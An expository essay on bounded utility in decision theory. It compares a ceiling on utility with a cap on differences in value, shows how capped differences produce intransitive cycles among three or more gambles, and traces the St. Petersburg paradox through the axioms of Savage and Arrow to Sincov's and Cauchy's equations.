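# Bounded utility and comparisons among three or more options

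## What a utility function is, and why a third option matters

Decision theory studies how a person's preferences ought to fit together, especially when results depend on chance. Its standard tool is the utility function, which gives each possible result a number so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher average. A utility function is bounded when all its numbers lie between two fixed limits. Some writers would instead limit the difference between two options, a choice that matters only when there are more than two possible results. A bounded utility function ranks any number of gambles in one consistent order, but today's choice can then depend on goods in distant places that nobody can affect. A limit on differences avoids that dependence but can rank three gambles in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Measuring every option against one fixed option removes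 the circle, but the ranking then depends on which option is fixed.

### Preferences, gambles and the numbers behind them

An outcome is a final result, with everything in it that matters to the person choosing. A state is one way chance may fall out, and a gamble assigns an outcome to each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has a homely example. A cook who cracks one more egg into the omelette gets a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten; a cook who leaves the egg alone gets a small omelette in both states. Expected utility theory takes the utility u of the outcome in each state, multiplies it by the probability of that state and adds up the products:

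p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

One should prefer the option with the larger sum. If the large omelette has utility 10, the small one 6 and the ruined one 0, the cook should crack the egg whenever the chance that it is fresh exceeds 0.6.

Sums like this can describe a person only if the person's preferences meet certain conditions. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the person holds at least one to be at least as good as the other. It is not obvious that this holds for very different options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X violates transitivity. If they hold Z, they will trade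 it for Y, trade Y for X, and then pay a little to get Z back, ending up with what they started with but less money. Philosophers dispute whether this makes the preferences irrational, but no utility function fits them, because it would have to give X a higher number than Y, Y a higher number than Z, and Z a higher number than X.

If a person's preferences are complete, we can always describe their choice between two options as picking the one with the higher number. The political scientist Hannu Nurmi points out that completeness is not enough with three or more options, since a person can have a preference about every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

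If every outcome is certain, the numbers only need to be in the right order. If outcomes are uncertain, the distances between the numbers also matter. For example, an even chance between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and ranks above the first.

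Expected utility needs numbers whose differences are meaningful, and we can get them from a person's attitude to gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok as a holiday, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, but on every permissible scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the distance from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is the remaining quarter. The whole difficulty with limits on differences comes from the simple fact that these two steps add up to the full distance.

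### Why anyone wants a limit

Utility differs from goodness. Let v measure how good an outcome is, in units such as lives saved, money or years of happy life. It may have no upper limit, since saving twice as many lives may be twice as good however large the number already is. Expected value is the average of v, just as expected utility is the average of u. The number u only has to rank gambles correctly, and it can level off while v keeps rising. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain this levelling off as risk aversion. For example, a person who would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11 has a u that rises less from 10 to 11 than from 9 to 10. A u that levels off may still have no upper limit. The square root of v rises ever more slowly but eventually passes every number, whereas v/(v + 10) stays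 below 1 for all v from zero up.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utility, describes "bounded" as having a maximum and a minimum. This is slightly too strong, because v/(v + 10) has a ceiling that it never reaches. An unbounded utility function can still have only finite values. A comment under the essay gives the example of the number of paper clips in the universe, which has no upper limit even though every particular count is finite.

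Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the case for a ceiling with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and so on for 50,000 trades. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years grows by a factor of 9.99. Someone who counts every year equally and goes by expected value accepts every trade. The final ticket is good for a number of years written as a one followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in a thousand billion billion, and the person dies that night.

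Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better. A theory that ranks options by expected value is reckless exactly when v has no upper bound. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize beats the sure payoff if the prize is worth more than a trillion times as much, and if v has no upper bound, there is always such a prize. The same weakness leads to Pascal's mugging, which the LessWrong article *Pascal's Mugging* describes as a puzzle in which tiny probabilities of hugely important outcomes dominate a person's decisions.

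A ceiling on u stops the trading early. With u = v/(v + 10), the dying person makes four trades, up to 10,000 years, and refuses the fifth because u is already 0.999, and ten times as many years cannot make up for the lost thousandth of a chance. Beckstead and Thomas do not consider this a satisfactory result. They call such a theory timid because it requires people to pass up a gain of any size to avoid a slight increase in risk. They also prove that every theory of how to value gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive.

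### Two places to put the limit

The calculation with v/(v + 10) bounds totals by applying a bounded increasing function to the whole value of each outcome before taking expectations. To bound differences, we instead subtract the value of Y's outcome from the value of X's outcome in each state, apply a bounded increasing function f to the difference, and weight the result by the state's probability. X is better than Y when the expected value of f(v(x) − v(y)) is positive. An advantage for X must count as much in its favor as an equal advantage for Y counts against it, so f(−d) = −f(d).

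St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, recommends an S-shaped f for weighing the difference an act makes relative to some default. One example given is the arctangent, which is close to proportional for small differences and nearly flat for large ones. A cap is even simpler, since it counts a difference in full up to some limit and counts anything larger as the limit.

Taking differences does no harm by itself. In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed weighting uncapped differences in utility by the probabilities of the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule agrees with expected utility when there are finitely many states. This is because the average of the differences then equals the difference of the averages, an equality that a bounded f breaks.

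Differences are appealing partly because people who want to do good often think in terms of making a difference. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, find this natural and common, but argue that on at least some ways of defining it, wanting to make a difference is not equivalent to wanting the world to be better. Differences are also appealing for a more technical reason, because subtraction removes whatever two options have in common. Bounded totals include it, and Beckstead and Thomas object that splendid events in remote galaxies long ago could then bring the world close to the ceiling and make helping the poor today nearly worthless.

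For example, suppose three outcomes are worth 20, 10 and 0, and again let u = v/(v + 10). Their utilities are 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so getting 10 for certain is exactly as good as a 0.75 chance of 20 and otherwise nothing. Now suppose another galaxy contains 990 units of value that nobody can affect. The outcomes are then worth 1,010, 1,000 and 990, and the break-even chance falls from 0.75 to about 0.505. Someone choosing between the middle outcome for certain and a 0.6 chance of the best outcome, otherwise the worst, should therefore take the gamble only if the distant value exists. If differences in value are instead capped at 10, the break-even chance is 0.5 with or without the distant value.

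### Three outcomes worth 20, 10 and 0

We can call these outcomes A, B and C, leave out the galaxy, and keep the cap at 10. A's advantage over B scores 10, and so does B's advantage over C. A's advantage over C would score 20, but the cap reduces it to 10.

No utility function has these differences. If u(A) exceeds u(B) by 10 and u(B) exceeds u(C) by 10, then u(A) exceeds u(C) by 20. Choosing another unit or another zero does not help, because a new unit multiplies every difference by the same factor and a new zero leaves the differences unchanged. The problem remains even without the cap's flat top. The arctangent never stops rising, but it gives about 1.471 for each difference of 10 and 1.521 for the difference of 20, where a utility function would need 2.942. Both the cap and the arctangent lack additivity over triples, which requires the number for (x, z) to equal the number for (x, y)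 plus the number for (y, z).

Without B, the conflict disappears. With only A and C, there is only one score to reproduce, and setting u(A) = 10 and u(C) = 0 reproduces it. Averaging capped differences then ranks any number of gambles between A and C in the same order as averaging u.

Put B back, and nothing goes wrong as long as the outcomes come for certain. A capped difference is positive exactly when the difference is positive, so A ranks above B, B above C, and A above C. That order is transitive, and v itself gives numbers that fit it. Someone who tried the rule only on sure things would never find a fault in it. The sizes of the scores begin to matter when probabilities set an advantage in one state against a disadvantage in another, as with these gambles over three equally likely states:

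| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Z | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Compared with Y, X is 10 better in state 1, 10 better in state 2 and 20 worse in state 3. Without a cap, they tie. With the cap, the loss of 20 counts as 10, so X wins with an expected score of (10 + 10 − 10)/3, or 10/3. Y beats Z by the same score, with the large loss in state 2, and Z beats X, with the large loss in state 1, so the comparisons form a cycle. Yet all three gambles give a one-in-three chance of each outcome, so every utility function, bounded or not, gives them the same expected utility.

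A person who faces only X and Y can choose X because they rank it above Y, even though that ranking is, strictly speaking, already inconsistent with every utility function. They are left without a best choice only when Z is also available, because each option then ranks below another.

Preferences among sure outcomes are transitive here only because a single measure ranks them. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, builds a cycle that involves no chance. Fred can have pizza for 2 dollars, spaghetti for 4 or saltimbocca for 6. He likes each dish better than the cheaper one, and he hardly notices a 2-dollar difference in price but does notice a 4-dollar one. Baumann scores each step up in taste at 0.3 and both steps together at 0.6, so the taste scores add up, but the price scores do not. Paying 2 dollars more subtracts 0.001, and paying 4 dollars more subtracts 0.799. Spaghetti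 therefore beats pizza by 0.299, saltimbocca beats spaghetti by 0.299, and pizza beats saltimbocca by 0.199. Baumann considers Fred perfectly rational. He answers the objection that anything with numbers attached must be transitive by saying that his numbers apply to differences between options, not to the options themselves. He still requires transitivity when only one criterion counts, as is the case for A, B and C when they are certain. In a gamble, the separate states act as the criteria, as taste and price do for Fred.

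The same thing happens with the devil's tickets. If differences are capped at 100 years, and each new ticket works only in states where the old one would have worked too, then every trade is an improvement. Within those states, each trade offers a 99.9% chance of a gain that counts as at least 9 years and a 0.1% chance of a loss that counts as at most 100. But the first ticket is much better than the last. Switching from the first to the last offers a chance of less than one in a thousand billion billion of a gain that counts as 100 years, and an almost certain loss of a year. Beckstead and Thomas expect most people to feel both that each trade is a good one and that making all of them is mad. A cap on differences agrees with both feelings by giving up transitivity.

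## 1728 to the 1970s: bounded utility and the expected utility axioms

The devil's tickets belong to a family of gambling puzzles that goes back to 1713. Utility theory began as an attempt to solve the first of these puzzles, and its earliest version put a ceiling on utility. Two centuries later, mathematicians and economists derived expected utility from conditions on preferences, and some found that their conditions also implied a ceiling.

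### The St. Petersburg gamble

Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, described the puzzle in a letter of 1713, using a die. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, another Swiss mathematician, sent him a simpler version. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If we count in ducats, the player wins 1 if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 on the third, 8 on the fourth, and so on. The expected value is

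½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

Each further toss adds half a ducat to the game's expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who goes by expected value should therefore pay any price for a game that pays at most 2 ducats three times in four. Every prize is still finite, since the coin lands heads after some finite number of tosses with probability 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes Cramer's solution from the same letter. He wrote that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that twenty million is of no more use to them than ten million. With a ceiling of ten million ducats, the first 24 tosses add half a ducat each and all later tosses together add about 0.6, so the game is worth about 12.6 ducats. Raising the ceiling to twenty million adds another half a ducat. This is a bounded utility function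 in the modern sense, with u equal to v up to the ceiling and constant beyond it.

Cramer knew that people would object to the flat part, so he offered an alternative in which utility is the square root of the money. The game's expected utility is then about 1.71, the square root of 2.9, so the game is worth about 2.9 ducats. The square root gives this finite value without a ceiling, so at this point utility did not seem to need one.

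Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli independently came to a similar view. His 1738 paper, published in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, gave the game its name. An English translation appeared in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. Bernoulli imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The man could reasonably sell it for 9,000 ducats, although its expected value is 10,000, while a rich man would be foolish to refuse it at that price. Bernoulli concludes that the value of a gamble depends on what its owner already has.

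He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to existing wealth. Someone with wealth x who gains a tiny amount dx gains utility dy = b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these steps from a starting wealth a gives

y = b log(x/a)

On this scale every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. An even chance of ending up with 50 or 150 ducats is as good as having √(50 × 150) ducats, a little under 87, for certain. So if two players each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair toss, the bet leaves each of them worse off by the equivalent of more than 13 ducats. To someone who owns nothing else, Cramer's coin game is worth 2 ducats.

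### Menger's argument for a ceiling

The logarithm works here only because the prizes grow slowly enough. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that prizes that grow faster bring the problem back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with prizes of 100 dollars for heads on the first toss, 10,000 on the second, 100 million on the third, and a one followed by 2ⁿ zeros on toss n. If utility is the logarithm to base 10, these prizes have utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

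HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox* describes how to construct a game with infinite expected utility for any utility function u that has no upper limit. Some outcome x₁ has a utility of at least 2, some outcome x₂ has a utility of at least 4, and for every n some outcome xₙ has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. The player receives xₙ if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible toss adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total has no limit. For Cramer's square root function, prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on are enough. If u never exceeds some number M, no outcome has a utility of 2ⁿ once 2ⁿ is larger than M, and no gamble can have an expected utility above M. Ruling out a similar game with ever larger losses requires a lower limit on u.

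Menger thought it clear that no normal person would stake a fortune on such a game. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) disputes this because of the prizes Menger used. They were w·exp(2ⁿ) − w, where w is the player's wealth, so even the smallest is more than six times w, and a player who pays their whole fortune for a ticket is certain to profit. If the price is so high that the player could end up with nothing, the logarithm is undefined, which the paper treats as advice not to buy. So someone with logarithmic utility would refuse a high enough price for Menger's game.

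This is a good objection to Menger's remark about ticket prices, but infinite expected utility also causes problems when there is no ticket to buy. The philosopher James Joyce points out that a gamble with infinite expected utility ranks above every prize it can yield, which he finds absurd for someone who values gambles only for what they bring. Expected utility also fails to distinguish between two such gambles when one is obviously better. In Colyvan's Petrograd game, the player wins one unit of utility more than in the St. Petersburg game however the coin falls, yet both games have infinite expected utility. Colyvan's uncapped differences correctly favor the Petrograd game, because the difference is 1 in every state and therefore 1 on average.

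A ceiling on utility avoids both problems but rules out some natural utility functions. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) objects that a ceiling excludes logarithmic utility and even linear utility, which gives the old rule of expected value that utility theory was supposed to generalize.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Cramer and Bernoulli took it for granted that people should go by average utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this from conditions on preferences. Their gambles are lotteries, which simply give each outcome a probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version there are four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which the previous section introduced. The others are:

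- **Continuity:** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then for some probability p, Y is exactly as good as a gamble that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z.
- **Independence:** X is at least as good as Y exactly when a chance p of X, otherwise Z, is at least as good as a chance p of Y, otherwise Z. This holds for every Z and every p above zero.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function u. As in the holiday example, only the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, so the functions that represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form au + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

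The proof is short if there is a best outcome T and a worst outcome W. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as a ticket that gives T with some probability, u(x), and W otherwise. If a gamble gives x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, independence allows us to replace each outcome with its matching ticket. The result is a single ticket that gives T with probability p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, which is the gamble's expected utility. A ticket with a larger chance of T is better, so the gamble with the higher expected utility is better.

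We chose the scale so that T has utility 1 and W has utility 0. With n outcomes, the person's preferences determine the other n − 2 utilities. With only two outcomes, there are no other utilities to determine, which is why a cap on differences is harmless in that case.

Four outcomes form six pairs, and a rule based on differences scores each pair separately. With a utility function, the three differences between neighboring outcomes add up to give the other three. Very simple gambles can show what happens when we cap those larger differences instead.

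### Four outcomes

Let the outcomes be A, B, C and D, from worst to best. Suppose someone finds B exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, and C exactly as good as an even chance of B or D. Set u(A) = 0 and u(D) = 1. Then u(B) is half of u(C), and u(C) is halfway between u(B) and 1. The only solution is u(B) = 1/3 and u(C) = 2/3.

These two preferences fix both free numbers, so they determine how the person must rank every other gamble over the four outcomes. For example, B must be as good as a gamble with a 1/3 chance of D and a 2/3 chance of A. We can also get this result by substitution. B is as good as an even chance of A or C, and C is as good as an even chance of B or D, so B is as good as a gamble with a 1/2 chance of A, a 1/4 chance of B and a 1/4 chance of D. If we keep replacing B in the same way, its chance shrinks towards zero, while the chance of D grows towards 1/4 + 1/16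 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3.

In this example, A, B, C and D have the values 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the cap on differences is 10. The table compares the capped rule with the utilities we have just found. A positive number means the first option is better. In the last row, one coin toss decides both gambles.

| First option | Second option | Average capped difference | Difference in expected u |
|---|---|---|---|
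| B | Even chance of A or C | (10 − 10)/2 = 0 | 0 |
| C | Even chance of B or D | (10 − 10)/2 = 0 | 0 |
| B | Even chance of A or D | (10 − 10)/2 = 0 | −1/6 |
| Even chance of A or D | Even chance of A or C | (0 + 10)/2 = 5 | 1/6 |

The capped rule gives the two ties that we started with. It also makes B as good as an even chance of A or D, because D's advantage of 20 over B counts as only 10. But a person who finds B as good as each gamble should find the two gambles equally good, and the rule prefers the one with D. This happens because the rule gives C and D the same advantage over B, but gives D an advantage of 10 over C when it compares them directly. Tossing a separate coin for each gamble lowers the average in the last row from 5 to 2.5, but the rule still prefers the gamble with D.

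The rule also fails the test we derived from the two ties, which requires B to be exactly as good as a gamble that gives D with probability 1/3 and A otherwise. Under the cap, B gains 10 relative to the gamble with probability 2/3 and loses 10 with probability 1/3, so B is better by 10/3.

Someone might reply that ties are delicate and that an inconsistency between them does not matter much. But a shift of one percentage point turns the ties into strict preferences:

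- B beats a 49% chance of D, otherwise A, by 0.2.
- A 51% chance of C, otherwise A, beats B by 0.2.
- The 49% chance of D beats the 51% chance of C by 4.7, if a single draw decides both.

The three options form a cycle. One of them is a certain outcome, and the other two have only two possible outcomes each.

### Finite values and infinite gambles

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require a ceiling on utility as long as every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose each outcome is a number of lives saved, and its utility u is that number. For any three numbers a < b < c, saving b lives is as good as saving c with probability (b − a)/(c − a) and a otherwise. Continuity therefore holds however large c is. The other three axioms also hold.

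Continuity rules out infinite values, but it does not force u to be bounded, because finite values can still rise without limit, as the count of paper clips does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that continuity does force u to be bounded, but its example includes a prize of infinite utility. The example compares a check for 2 dollars with a gamble between that prize and a check for 1 dollar. Any positive chance of the prize, however small, makes the gamble better than the 2 dollars, while no chance makes it worse, so no probability produces a tie.

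A ceiling on utility becomes hard to avoid when we add gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose Menger's game stops after k tosses and pays a consolation prize of utility 0 if heads has not come up. This stopped game has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of at least k. If all of Menger's prizes are better than the consolation prize, the full game never pays less than the stopped one. The full game should therefore be at least as good as the stopped game for every k, so no finite utility is high enough for it. It then violates continuity in the same way as a prize of infinite utility, even though each of its own prizes has finite utility.

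Alan Hájek and Harris Nover use the stopped games to draw the opposite conclusion. They keep unlimited utility and accept that the full game is worth any finite price. If we hold that a gamble that never pays less than another is at least as good, we can give up the ceiling on utility or keep continuity for every gamble, including infinite ones, but not both.

### Savage's seventh axiom

The statistician Leonard Savage made this choice without realizing it. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, his word for gambles. Every possible assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, including those with infinitely many different outcomes. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, calls this the most brilliant axiomatic theory of utility ever developed. In outline, its seven axioms are:

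- **P1:** Preferences are complete and transitive.
- **P2:** States in which two acts give the same outcome make no difference to which act is better.
- **P3:** If two acts differ only on an event that the person considers possible, and each gives a single outcome throughout that event, the act with the better outcome is better.
- **P4:** If someone would rather win a prize when B happens than when A happens, they would choose the same event for any other prize.
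- **P5:** The person is not indifferent among all outcomes.
- **P6:** If Y is better than X, then for any outcome we can divide the states into finitely many events so small that switching either act to that outcome on one of them leaves Y better.
- **P7:** If X is worse than every outcome that Y can give, X is not better than Y. If X is better than every outcome that Y can give, X is not worse than Y. The same holds within any event.

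Averaging capped differences satisfies P2, since equal outcomes have a difference of zero. What it violates is the transitivity in P1.

P6 serves as the continuity axiom. It implies, for instance, that someone who would rather have a penny than nothing should accept some tiny risk of death to get the penny. Fishburn explains that it rules out infinitely desirable and infinitely undesirable outcomes. The first six axioms imply that every event has a probability, that every outcome has a utility, and that expected utility ranks all acts with finitely many outcomes. P7 extends this ranking to all acts, and Fishburn's proof that utility has a ceiling depends on P7.

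The proof assumes that u has no upper limit and compares two games. The first is Menger's game, with ever better prizes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The second is the same except that a better prize replaces x₁.

1. Menger's game is better than any single outcome x. To see this, replace all the prizes above some prize y with y. The reduced game has finitely many outcomes, and if y is good enough, its expected utility is greater than u(x). The reduced game is therefore better than x. By P7, the full game is at least as good as the reduced one, because wherever they differ, y is worse than everything that the full game pays.
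2. The improved game is also better than any single outcome, for the same reason.
3. Menger's game is therefore better than everything that the improved game can pay, so by P7 it is at least as good as the improved game. The reverse is true as well, so the two are equally good.
4. But the improved game pays more half of the time and the same otherwise. By P2 and P3, it is better.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so u has an upper limit. A similar argument with ever worse outcomes gives a lower limit. Fishburn says the proof is essentially Savage's. When Savage wrote his book, he thought the seven axioms did not imply a bound. He and Fishburn discovered the mistake some years later, while working together on a related theory.

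How convincing the result is depends mainly on P7. The argument for P7 is that anyone who chooses Y will end up with one of Y's outcomes, and it is strange to choose Y if they would gladly swap any of those outcomes for X. But someone who believes in unlimited utility already thinks that Menger's game is better than each of its own prizes, so they can reasonably say that comparing games with single prizes is a poor guide, and that the improved game is better because it sometimes gives a better prize and never a worse one.

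They would still need something in place of P7, because the first six axioms do not guarantee expected utility for infinite gambles. Fishburn shows this with an example from Savage. A whole number is drawn in such a way that even numbers come up half of the time but each single number has probability zero. Utilities run from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A gamble's score is its expected utility plus a bonus equal to the probability of getting arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose a gamble gives 0 on odd numbers and n/(n + 1) on each even number n. Its expected utility and its bonus are both 1/2, so it scores 1 and beats a certain 0.9, even though 0.9 is the higher expected utility. These preferences satisfy P1 to P6. They violate P7, because this gamble beats every possible outcome of a second gamble, which gives the same on even numbers and 1/2 on odd ones, but loses to the second gamble itself.

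Another way to keep unlimited utility is to treat all gambles with infinite expected utility as equally good. This violates P2, as another of Savage's examples in Fishburn's book shows. Suppose two acts both give the St. Petersburg game if a coin lands heads, but on tails the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Both have infinite expected utility, so they count as equally good. If a fixed prize replaces the game in both acts, the first becomes better, even though both acts changed in the same way.

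Savage's theorem does not determine how high the upper bound on utility is. The functions v/(v + 10) and v/(v + 10²⁴) are both bounded, but the second is almost exactly proportional to v until v becomes astronomically large. Someone can therefore accept the theorem and still go by expected value in nearly every decision they face.

The theorem also limits differences in utility. If u always lies between 0 and 1, no two utilities can differ by more than 1. Conversely, if no two utilities differ by more than M, then all of them lie within M of the utility of any one outcome, so u is bounded. For a utility function, bounding differences is therefore equivalent to bounding totals. The two differ only when we cap differences in v.

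### Arrow's continuity condition

The economist Kenneth Arrow also derived a bound on utility, using a different condition for infinite gambles. He presented his theory in a lecture published in Helsinki in 1965 and revised it as *Exposition of the theory of choice under uncertainty* (1966). His condition, monotone continuity, concerns a series of events that shrink to nothing, so that each lies inside the one before and no state belongs to all of them. If X is better than Y, then switching X to some fixed outcome on an event far enough along the series leaves X better than Y. The same is true if we switch Y instead.

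To see why this leads to a ceiling, suppose again that u has no upper limit. Let X be Menger's game, and let Y be the same game with a worse first prize, so that X is better. For the shrinking events, take "no heads in the first toss", "no heads in the first two tosses" and so on, excluding the case where the coin never lands heads. Changing X to pay a fixed poor outcome on one of these events turns it into a stopped game with finite expected utility. By monotone continuity, the stopped X is still better than Y if it stops late enough. But if we also stop Y, and do so late enough, its expected utility exceeds that of the stopped X. The full Y is at least as good as the stopped Y, so it is better than the stopped X wherever X stops, which is a contradiction.

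*Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) presents as a theorem Arrow's result that any utility function meeting the conditions of his expected utility theorem has both an upper and a lower bound. Arrow also shared Menger's reason for thinking utility should be bounded, writing in 1970 that "such an assumption is needed to avoid" the St. Petersburg paradox.

### Objections in the 1970s

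One objection was that nobody can actually play these games. In 1975 Dagobert Brito argued that the tossing might take too long, since a player who can live to see only a limited number of tosses has a finite expected utility even if u is unbounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the game does not need a coin. A dart thrown at a line could land in the first half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on, with the same probabilities and no delay. Hájek and Michael Smithson give a more general reply. If there is any positive probability that an offer to play is genuine, the offer has infinite expected utility, so practical obstacles would have to make the game impossible, not just very unlikely.

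Robert Aumann objected in 1977 to the idea that people run out of things to want. Cramer's ceiling seems natural for money, because a person can buy only so much. But Aumann pointed out that a prize can also be an open-ended activity that leads to new experiences, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that might have spectacular results. This weakens Cramer's reason for a ceiling, but it does not affect the proofs based on Savage's and Arrow's axioms, which make no assumptions about what the outcomes are. If Aumann is right that some goods have no limit, one of those axioms must be wrong.

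In 1975, Heinz Skala gave up ordinary continuity and allowed utilities to be hyperreal numbers, which include infinite ones. An infinite gamble can then have a utility larger than every ordinary number, but the rule no longer places every gamble on a scale of ordinary numbers.

Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, kept ordinary numbers as utilities and restricted the gambles instead. He found axioms that hold exactly when some utility function u ranks the gambles under consideration by expected utility and makes each expected utility finite. Some of these gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, and u can be unbounded. For example, a game that gives a utility of n if the first heads comes on toss n has an expected utility of 2, although the utilities of its possible prizes have no upper limit. Menger's game must be excluded because its expected utility is infinite. The bound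 in Savage's theory therefore depends on his decision to count every assignment of outcomes to states as an act.

Fishburn's restriction works well for anyone who will never have to consider a game like Menger's. But anyone who thinks there is even a small chance of being offered one faces a gamble that Fishburn's theory does not cover. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, published in 1986, removes the bound from a theory like Savage's by dropping completeness, so some pairs of acts have no ranking.

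## 1926 to 1971: when comparisons of pairs fit a single scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Arrow all derived one number for each outcome from preferences among gambles. A rule that bounds differences starts with one number for each pair of outcomes. A short proof shows when such numbers come from a single utility function, and it rules out a bound on differences in v if v itself is unbounded. Between 1926 and 1971, economists, philosophers and psychologists studied people who can say which of two differences is larger but cannot put a number on either, and bounded numbers can describe those comparisons correctly.

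### Sincov's equation

Let D(x, y) be the number for the pair (x, y), positive if x is better than y. We want a function u such that D(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for every pair. Such a function exists exactly when

D(x, z) = D(x, y) + D(y, z)

for all x, y and z. This is additivity over triples, which mathematicians call Sincov's equation.

If D comes from u, the equation holds because u(x) − u(y) and u(y) − u(z) add up to u(x) − u(z). For the converse, we can fix any outcome z and define u(x) as D(x, z), the advantage of x over z. The equation then becomes u(x) = D(x, y) + u(y), so D(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The proof works for any number of outcomes, including infinitely many.

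Gronau (2014), in *Translation Equation and Sincov's Equation*, discusses an 1874 thesis by the logician Gottlob Frege and says that Frege solved the equation almost 30 years before Sincov. *Sincov's inequalities on topological spaces* (2018) treats the equation's multiplicative form, S(x, z) = S(x, y) × S(y, z). Its solutions, apart from the function that is zero everywhere, are ratios f(x)/f(y). Exchange rates are a familiar example. If a pound buys 1.25 dollars and a dollar buys 0.9 euros, a pound has to buy 1.125 euros, or a trader could profit by converting money through all three currencies and back to the first.

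For n outcomes, the equation imposes (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent conditions. Setting x = y = z gives D(x, x) = 0, which implies D(y, x) = −D(x, y), so each pair needs only one number, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A utility function supplies n numbers, but we can set one of them to zero, which leaves n − 1. (In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem we could also choose the unit, which left n − 2.) Subtracting n − 1 from n(n − 1)/2 gives the number of conditions.

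| Outcomes | Pairs | Free numbers in u | Independent conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |

Four outcomes a, b, c and d form four triples, but the equation imposes only three independent conditions on them, because if it holds for every triple that includes d, it also holds for a, b and c.

### Cauchy's equation

Now suppose D depends only on the difference in value, so that D(x, y) = f(v(x) − v(y)). If x is better than y by an amount a, and y is better than z by an amount b, then x is better than z by a + b. Sincov's equation becomes

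f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

This is Cauchy's equation. Suppose v can take any value. Then f(2a) = 2f(a), and repeating the step gives f(na) = n·f(a) for every whole number n. One whole unit consists of n steps of size 1/n, so f(1/n) = f(1)/n, and f(q) = q·f(1) for any fraction q. An irrational number such as √2 has fractions on both sides that are as close to it as we like. Since f is increasing, f(√2) lies between the values of f at those fractions, so it must be √2·f(1). So f is linear, meaning it multiplies every difference by the same constant. Cauchy's equation has other solutions, but they sometimes give a larger difference a smaller number, so they can't be used to weigh advantages.

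A linear f that is not zero everywhere is unbounded if differences in v are unbounded. This holds even if v skips some values. Suppose v has no upper limit, f is increasing, and f(d) is positive for some difference d. Then there is a series of outcomes, each better than the last by at least d. Each step scores at least f(d), so by additivity the outcome after n steps has an advantage of at least n·f(d) over the first. For large enough n, this exceeds any limit.

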